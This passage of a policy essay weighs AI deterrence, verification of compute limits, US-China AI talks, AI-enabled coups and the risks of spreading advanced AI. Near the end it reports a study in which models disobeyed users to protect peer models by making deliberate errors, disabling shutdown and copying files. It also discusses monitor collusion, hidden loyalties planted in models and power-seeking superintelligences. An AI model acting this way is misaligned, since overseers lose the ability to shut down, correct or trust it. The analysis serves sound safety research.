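Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that most forecasts expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. This reply is partly right, but a government that has prepared and announced a policy of sabotage is more likely to act on a mistaken report. A company could also switch its existing chips from serving customers to automated research without any change visible in satellite photographs.

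### Whether sabotage would work, and at what price

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a determined state could rebuild its data centres or move its work elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja stress how exposed AI development is now. They note that most laboratories have lax security, and they think a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Attacks on nuclear programmes offer some evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that probably disabled about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put far more people and money into a secret weapons programme. Stuxnet may have delayed Iran's programme somewhat, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues want sabotage to do, but the Iraqi case suggests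 that an attack can also make a government more determined and secretive.

The United States and China can retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran and Iraq could not. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might therefore decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear retaliation. Mazarr considers physical attacks even less credible, since he thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

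Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American statements in defence of MAIM. They argue that these statements show a threat can work without a precise threshold, because nobody has taken down the American power grid in a cyberattack. However, if American threats deter attacks on the power grid, they may also deter attacks on American data centres, and MAIM depends on a credible threat of those attacks.

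In 1963 President Kennedy's government considered attacking China's nuclear sites and sounded out the Soviet Union about helping. Khrushchev was not interested, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964 without interference. China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons then, but it can now.

A threat of sabotage may also become credible only late in a project. Suppose China would lose 100 points if America became dominant. Sabotage would prevent this half the time, but would carry a 10 per cent chance of a war in which China loses 200 points, an expected loss of 20. If China sees a 20 per cent chance that an American project will lead to dominance, sabotage prevents an expected loss of only 10. It becomes worthwhile when that chance passes 40 per cent, by which time the project may be nearly finished.

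### Red lines and hair triggers

No event in AI development is as unmistakable as a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney expect a state to advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Most people also regard training an AI model as normal business and would find a missile strike on a data centre outrageous.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of an intelligence recursion as a red line and expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the danger. Governments could clarify other limits through talks. If talks failed, they could use early acts of sabotage to show a rival that it had gone too far.

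Using sabotage as a warning may be harder than it sounds. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends developing sabotage that leaves few traces, because training runs often fail even without interference. If a company blames a failed run on faulty equipment, it will not realise that a foreign government has sent it a warning.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expected the result to be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with near-paranoia. Arnold describes how one side could strike first because it suspects that the other is about to sabotage its project, much like Schelling's householder and burglar. The RAND essay also called threats of sabotage coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja consider them self-defence against a state seeking total power, but in a crisis each government may sincerely see itself as the defender.

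Two RAND proposals from 2026 aim to make AI less vulnerable instead. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. He also wants the United States to improve its intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and above all become more resilient by dispersing and protecting its data centres and preparing society for AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

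Hendrycks and colleagues fear that this kind of protection would shield a state's bid for dominance. That risk depends largely on what the state protects. Stronger defences for power grids and hospitals make a state less afraid of its rival's AI without threatening anybody. A fortified laboratory is harder for a rival to accept, because the rival cannot be sure what the laboratory will produce.

### Limits that both sides can check

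Rivals could instead agree not to build the most dangerous systems. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a voluntary pause would fail because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out what it would take to remove that suspicion.

Under the plan Barnett considers, states would ban training runs that use more than a certain amount of computation. They would gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that made the ban easier to evade. Each state would let the others verify its compliance. People could still use existing AI models.

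The plan concentrates on training because training is much easier to monitor than the use of a finished model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run a copy. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner cannot prove that it has deleted every copy, because even the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive.

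A fixed limit would also become less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A dangerous model that needs 100,000 chips today would, in three years, need about 3,700 at the slowest rate and less than one at the fastest. States would therefore have to restrict research as well as chips, and checking what scientists are working on is harder than counting chips.

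### How inspection can expose a state to attack

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping an agreement, but not so much that they help a rival attack that state. Sometimes no inspection can meet both conditions.

One example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations weapons inspectors wanted access to sites belonging to the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. The United States used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services, and American and British forces targeted some of them when they bombed Iraq in December 1998. Even a government with no banned weapons might refuse inspections that could expose its security services to spying and attack.

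Suppose two rivals will trust an agreement only if inspectors have at least a 60 per cent chance of catching a violation, and each will accept inspections only if they raise the chance of a successful attack on it by at most 20 percentage points. If every 10 points of detection raise the chance of a successful attack by 5 points, adequate inspections raise it by 30, and the rivals cannot agree. If a better method raises it by only 2 points for every 10 of detection, adequate inspections raise it by 12, and an agreement is possible.

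Satellites can see large AI data centres, so their locations are hard to keep secret. The inside is more sensitive, because an inspector might learn how to copy a model or break into the network that trains it. Barnett expects governments to be especially reluctant to open military data centres and secret research programmes.

Barnett nevertheless finds some encouragement in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But both countries had submarines at sea that inspectors could not find, so they could reveal much about their other forces and keep the ability to retaliate. A state with one leading AI project has no equivalent hidden force to rely on if it opens that project to inspectors.

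Threats of sabotage make limits even harder to verify. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threats will give states leverage to demand inspections, but a state that expects sabotage also has more reason to keep inspectors out, since they could learn where an attack would do the most damage.

### Guarantees built into chips

Engineers hope to ease this trade-off by building some of the inspection into the chips. A chip could report where it is, or show that it is running an existing model rather than training a new one, without revealing the model. More ambitious designs, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would prevent a chip from doing prohibited work. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI inspectors that would examine a facility's code on site and report only whether it complied.

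These methods are not ready, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that flexible guarantees might take several more years to develop. The guarantees would have to withstand a government that owned the chips and could take them apart in private, and they would provide no information about older or smuggled chips that lacked them. If rivals did not trust the technology, they could switch their chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. That would be convincing, but nobody could use the chips while they were off.

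### Promises not to exploit a lead

If one state is likely to pull ahead anyway, it may want to reassure its rivals so that they do not attack first. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest examine how the United States could do this.

Spending money to prove good intentions would not help. A costly mobilisation can prove resolve because a bluffer gains less from being believed than a resolved state does, but a state that lies about its restraint gains more than an honest one. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 40 to the leading state. If that state secretly plans to dominate its rivals, peace also gives it the chance to do so, which is worth another 100. An honest state would pay up to 40 to have its promise believed, while a dishonest one would pay up to 140.

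A penalty for breaking the promise is more useful, but in Patell and Guest's model it must be at least as large as the gain from breaking it. Damage to America's reputation would probably not be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might be unable to punish a country that had become so much stronger than them.

Patell and Guest therefore consider a range of other measures, of which the last three in the table are highly speculative.

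| Proposal | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI models | Developers instruct models to respect other countries' sovereignty | Models do not reliably follow their instructions |
| Checks by Congress | The president has to consult Congress before a first strike and report covert action sooner | An attack by AI might not meet the legal definition of armed conflict |
| Escrow | The United States keeps many of its AI chips in another country, which can destroy them if it breaks its promise | It might attack that country at the same time |
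| Active shields | Weapons can fire only after an enemy has attacked | Rivals have to believe that no ordinary weapons remain |
| Automatic degradation | An American first strike locks or destroys important American assets | A rival might fake the evidence that triggers it |

A bill proposed in 2014 would have defined significant armed conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI systems might not meet that definition, because it might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

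Escrow would let the United States keep using the chips remotely while it behaved well. But a penalty that seems large today may seem small after rapid economic growth. Assets worth 5 per cent of the American economy would be worth only 0.5 per cent of an economy ten times the size. Some measures could also alarm the governments they were supposed to calm. For example, new rules for AI weapons might lead those governments to think that the United States expected to have such weapons soon.

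Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where rivals are unsure what AI can do. Suppose China would lose 100 if the United States destroyed its independence and 40 in a preventive war. It would attack only if it put the chance of losing its independence above 40 per cent. If it were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, American promises would have to persuade it that the chance of abuse was below 40 per cent. But suppose China sees only a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would gain it. The chance of China losing its independence is then at most 30 per cent, so it would not attack even if it were sure that the United States would abuse the advantage.

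### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xi and President Trump went a little further during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Both governments said they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in or by November, and set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The texts are almost identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. *Urgent* (2026), a notice from China's state news agency, Xinhua, gives the same terms.

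The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting also said that "AI must be kept under human control". In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) reads this as echoing the 2024 statement. The new wording covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer and does not specifically mention military AI.

| Step | What it commits the governments to do | What it leaves open |
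|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions, 2024 | Keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | What counts as control, and how anyone would check |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Meet and exchange views | Whether the talks lead to any limits |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Set up a means of communication | Which incidents to report |
| Human control of AI, 2026 | Nothing specific | Which systems it covers, and what counts as control |

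Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the channel have no means of verification or enforcement. They would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance between them. Lonergan therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce secrecy and accidents, rather than arms control.

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but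 Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due, and it is unclear whether they took place as planned.

The incident channel could be useful even without binding rules. If a Chinese company's AI system broke into an American power company without anyone's orders, Beijing could warn Washington before US officials discovered the intrusion and assumed Beijing had ordered it. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message, so Washington would still want evidence.

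No one has yet explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to report. A channel also works only if someone answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

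### What threats and limits need to preserve parity

Threats of sabotage preserve parity in AI only if both sides are about equally vulnerable. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, because China is a closed society and its leading companies have close ties to the state. If so, China could hold back American projects more easily than the United States could hold back Chinese ones, and could use sabotage to gain a lead.

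Equal limits on training can also favour the state with more chips. Suppose a banned model takes 10 million chip-days to train, meaning the work that 10 million chips do in a day. A state with 500,000 suitable chips could break the agreement and finish in 20 days, while a state with 100,000 would need 100 days. If inspectors and other governments need 30 days to notice and respond, the agreement restrains only the weaker state. The United States had about the same five-to-one lead over China in AI chip clusters in 2025, so China would have reason to demand limits on chips as well as on training, or some means of switching American chips off quickly. The United States would have to give up part of its lead, which Trump has shown no wish to do.

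Limits also need some threat behind them. Barnett accepts that states might, in extreme cases, have to stop a violation by force, and cites Hendrycks and colleagues on this. Hendrycks and Khoja see sabotage threats as a route to enforceable agreements. An agreement would make such threats safer, because a state would be responding to a breach of rules both sides had accepted rather than to its own guess about what a rival's laboratory might achieve. But a government needs its rival's consent to reach an agreement, while it can start preparing sabotage on its own.

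## Spreading advanced AI among many holders

Governments can threaten one another's AI projects or agree to limit them, but private companies build most of the advanced AI. Segal calls the leading laboratories geopolitical actors. They could set safety standards before governments do, or cut a weaker state off from their models during a tax dispute. If AI systems come to pursue aims of their own, they will hold power too. Parity in AI could therefore mean equality among three companies, a thousand small groups or the AI systems themselves, and some of these arrangements would be safer than others.

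### How a few people could seize a state

The main argument for spreading advanced AI is that nobody could then use it to dominate everyone else. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this argument to politics within a country. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

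A coup today needs many people's cooperation. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but special forces commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Plotters who commanded autonomous weapons would not need to persuade soldiers.

Forethought describes three ways to gain that kind of command. A head of state could insist that military robots obey the president, and the designers might not specify how the robots should respond to illegal orders. A company's chief executive could have AI systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later generations until the armed forces bought a model that had it. Or a few people with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hack robots that the army already owned, or to run an automated weapons factory with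 no workers to raise the alarm. They might not need to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

Forethought expects fewer people to have access to the most advanced AI. Rising costs may leave fewer companies at the frontier, and AI may replace the researchers within each company who now work with the best models. Axios reports that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far stronger than their public ones. This suggests that outsiders already lack access to the best systems, though it does not show that only a few insiders have it.

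### Shared access as a remedy

If several groups have equally good AI, one group can find a hidden loyalty that another missed, or fix a weakness before a plotter exploits it. Forethought therefore recommends that developers share their systems' capabilities, but not every capability with everyone.

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Strategic advice | The public where possible, otherwise at least auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
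| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Hacking | People who protect critical systems, before anyone else |
| Weapons design | Few people, with several government bodies supervising them |

Forethought also advises armed forces to buy AI from several independent developers, so that no single developer could turn the whole force against the state. A single national AI project would remove this protection. Nobody outside the project would have the expertise to check its systems, and the AI that its auditors used might share any hidden loyalty in those systems. Forethought accepts that a single project could reduce racing and make theft harder, but would avoid one unless other risks made it necessary.

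Parity among companies offers less protection against a government with authority over all of them. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which Segal interprets as an apparent attempt to punish it and intimidate others. Equally good competitors make such pressure more effective, because a government can replace a company that refuses an order. They restrain the government only if they all refuse the same things, or if courts and legislatures back a company that refuses.

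### More holders, more chances of catastrophe

The main argument against spreading AI is that each new holder might misuse it. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, models this danger for any technology that could end civilisation. If E holders each have a probability P of using it in any given year, the chance that civilisation survives for y years is

(1 − P)^(E × y).

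Suppose each holder independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. With three holders, the chance of catastrophe within a year is 1 − 0.999³, or about 0.3 per cent. With a thousand, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The cumulative chance would reach 50 per cent after about 231 years with three holders and after about eight months with a thousand.

The model assumes that holders act independently, that their number and the risk from each stay the same, and that the first use always succeeds. The 0.1 per cent is only an illustration. Sotos counts just two people who could end civilisation today, the leaders of the United States and Russia, but worries that biotechnology could add many more. About 180,000 people authored or co-authored at least five scientific publications on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Sotos would also count any AI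 system with the means to end civilisation.

A defence that stopped 99 per cent of attempts would cut the yearly risk posed by a thousand holders from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. To make a thousand holders as safe as three without any defence, it would have to stop 99.7 per cent of attempts, and for a million holders, 99.9997 per cent. Defenders would have better AI too, so they might produce a vaccine within days against a virus that would be devastating today. But Sotos points out that each new kind of attack may need its own defence, which people have to manufacture, distribute and use in time.

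How much policing helps depends on how the risk is distributed among holders. Suppose 999 of the thousand holders would never use the technology and one certainly would. The average risk per holder is still 0.1 per cent, but catastrophe is certain within the year unless the police find that one person, which would eliminate the risk. If every holder instead has the same small chance of a terrible accident, there is no culprit to find in advance, and better safety equipment would help more than background checks.

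*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the materials would be nearly hopeless, and a bomb would eventually be used by someone in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom thinks surviving such an invention would take surveillance good enough to stop almost any individual in time, and some means of making every state cooperate. He leaves open whether a technology this dangerous remains to be discovered. If one does, the surveillance needed to make wide access safe would give whoever controlled it much of the concentrated power that spreading AI was meant to prevent.

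### One superintelligent system or many

The holders might also be AI systems that answer to nobody. In their draft *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that superintelligent systems exist and seek power, and ask whether one would eliminate the rest. In their simplest model, the system that develops first attacks as soon as it can, while a later one prepares a defence. The leader wins permanently if

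attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how much later the follower begins to develop. If the lag is 60 days, an attack takes 6 days to prepare and a defence takes 3, the leader strikes long before the follower is ready on day 63. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, the follower is safe from day 18. How long each system takes to develop does not matter, provided it is the same for both. But if the lag is longer than the attack time, even an instant defence comes too late. A lag of several months, like the one between the best American and Chinese models today, would be fatal if an attack took only weeks.

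More realistic versions let each system choose whether to attack, defend itself or pursue other goals. A system that does not know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, because its attack is less likely to succeed and a rival may already be preparing its own. More rivals strengthen this effect. If a system has a 90 per cent chance of defeating each rival, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of defeating all of them is 59 per cent with five rivals and 35 per cent with ten.

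Uncertainty makes war more likely in Fearon's account but less likely in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's. This is partly because they assume that the systems will not bargain, so there is no deal for uncertainty to prevent. They also assume that a completed defence stops every attack. Without a reliable defence, fear of a rival could make a system strike first, like Schelling's householder who meets a burglar.

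Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer with many superintelligent systems than with one. They suppose that each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. A single system would then have a one in ten chance of being on humanity's side, whereas in a large population about a tenth of the systems would be.

The benefit depends on what a friendly minority can do. With 20 systems, the chance that at least one is friendly is 88 per cent, but the chance that most are is less than one in a million. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that people could also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do, but this works only if their help can change who wins. Compared with superintelligent systems, people might be more like eighteenth-century Poland, whose three large neighbours did not need it as an ally.

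The systems' values may also be correlated. If developers all use similar training methods, whatever makes one system unfriendly may make the others unfriendly too, and 20 systems would offer little more hope than one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves warn that long wars between AI systems could kill human bystanders. They add that starting more AI projects would shorten the lag but also make it harder for humanity to avoid building power-seeking systems at all.

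### Unrestrained competition or a single authority

Many AI systems could together do great harm without fighting one another or planning anything. In a story from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021), companies begin to automate their management. Those that do outcompete the rest, and soon they trade with one another too quickly for people to follow. Countries that regulate them lose business and relax their rules. For years people enjoy cheap goods, but eventually the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

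No company or AI system in the story sets out to destroy humanity, and shutting one down would only leave more business for its competitors. Critch concludes that making each system safe may not be enough unless people also reduce the pressure to compete. The story shows how such a disaster could happen but not how likely it is, and it requires governments everywhere to fail for years. But it does illustrate a drawback of parity. If a safety test delays a new model by a month, a company with a six-month lead can run the test and stay ahead, while one of five evenly matched companies may lose its customers to the other four.

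A rule binding all five would remove that penalty, but only an authority above them could enforce it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) covers the extreme case. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could end arms races and stop competition from pushing society in a direction nobody wants.

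The drawback of a singleton is that a bad one would harm everyone at once, and people would have no other country to flee to or learn from. In 1989, by contrast, thousands of East Germans escaped to West Germany through Hungary, which helped to bring down their government. Bostrom also warns that a singleton could use surveillance and other technology to make itself permanent.

Defenders of concentrated control can argue that a sole ruler with a loyal superintelligence would be kinder than past rulers. Rulers have often been cruel because they feared overthrow or wanted their subjects' wealth. This one would be safe, could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, and would have centuries of good advice. On this view, several rulers competing for supremacy would be more dangerous than one who had already won.

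But unaccountable rulers have a discouraging record. Leopold II was a constitutional king in Belgium but an absolute ruler in the Congo, where his agents used murder and mutilation to force people to collect rubber. A ruler with advanced AI would not need forced labour, but would also lose a practical reason to keep people alive. The ruler could also order the AI to flatter instead of advise. There is strong reason not to rely on the optimistic theory about completely secure rulers, because no such ruler has ever existed to test it, and if it proved wrong there might be no way to remove the ruler.

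### Whether AI systems would check one another

Developers could try to keep AI systems in check by having them monitor one another. Parity in capability would help, since a weak monitor may miss what a stronger system hides, but the monitor must also report what it finds.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that spreading advanced AI among many holders would stabilise international order. Researchers gave various tasks to eight leading models from American and Chinese developers, and told each model about its past dealings with another. All eight sometimes disobeyed their users' instructions to protect the other model, although nobody had asked them to protect it. Their methods included making deliberate errors, disabling a shutdown process and copying the other model's files elsewhere. The rate of such behaviour reached 99 per cent in some conditions.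 Models protected even peers that they recognised as uncooperative, and tried harder to preserve themselves when a peer was present.

According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation implies a plan to gain power, and an aversion that extended to people might even keep AI systems from attacking them. Still, a monitor that prevented anyone from shutting down a dangerous system would be a poor safeguard.

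Researchers also have to distinguish talk of collusion from actual collusion. *Colosseum* (2026) audits groups of AI agents by comparing their instructions with their messages and actions. Agents may collude without being told to, so reading their instructions is not enough. Reading only their messages can lead researchers to overestimate the danger, because agents may agree to collude and then barely do so.

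Similar AI systems can fail together even if they do not cooperate. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns that AI agents that share a flaw may all reach the same wrong answer, and their agreement then looks reliable. If three independent monitors each miss 10 per cent of attacks, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three, but three copies that miss the same attacks still let 10 per cent through.

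These findings make it unwise to assume that equally powerful AI systems will be rivals, though they do not show that such systems would unite to take power from people. Systems that wanted power might cooperate out of self-interest, as Hitler and Stalin did when they divided Poland. Monitors from different developers, with different training, would be less likely to share a flaw, though the eight models that protected their peers came from six developers.

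### A few accountable holders

Giving a handful of holders equal power is very different from giving it to everyone. Suppose each holder has a 2 per cent chance per year of trying to seize power, and each of the others has a 70 per cent chance of stopping the attempt. Each holder also has Sotos's 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that nobody can stop. With n holders, the yearly chance of a successful seizure is roughly n × 0.02 × 0.3ⁿ⁻¹.

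| Holders | Successful seizure of power | Catastrophic misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.54% | 0.3% | 0.84% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 0.5% | 0.58% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 63% | 63% |

With these invented numbers, having five holders is safest. Other numbers would give a different answer, but in general the first few rivals greatly reduce the danger of domination, while later ones mostly add to the danger of misuse.

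This works only if the rivals are roughly equal. If one of the five were so far ahead that each of the others had only a 30 per cent chance of stopping it, its yearly chance of seizing power would be about 0.5 per cent, six times the combined figure for five equals. The rivals' chances of stopping an attempt also have to be independent. If the four rivals always succeeded or failed together, the yearly chance of a seizure would be 3 per cent, higher than with a single holder.

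Accountability can reduce both dangers. Auditors may discover a hidden loyalty before anyone can use it, and a court or legislature may stop a company from taking a reckless risk. Parity among laboratories does not by itself provide either safeguard, so five secretive laboratories could be more dangerous than three that outsiders inspect.

Many people can also use advanced AI without possessing it. If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can refuse a request for help with a biological weapon and close the user's account. If these controls work, the company's customers are not holders in Sotos's sense. Once a company publishes the model, anyone can copy it and try to remove its restrictions, and the company cannot take it back. A company that keeps its model private can still misuse it or deny it to others, so such a company needs capable rivals and outside supervision.
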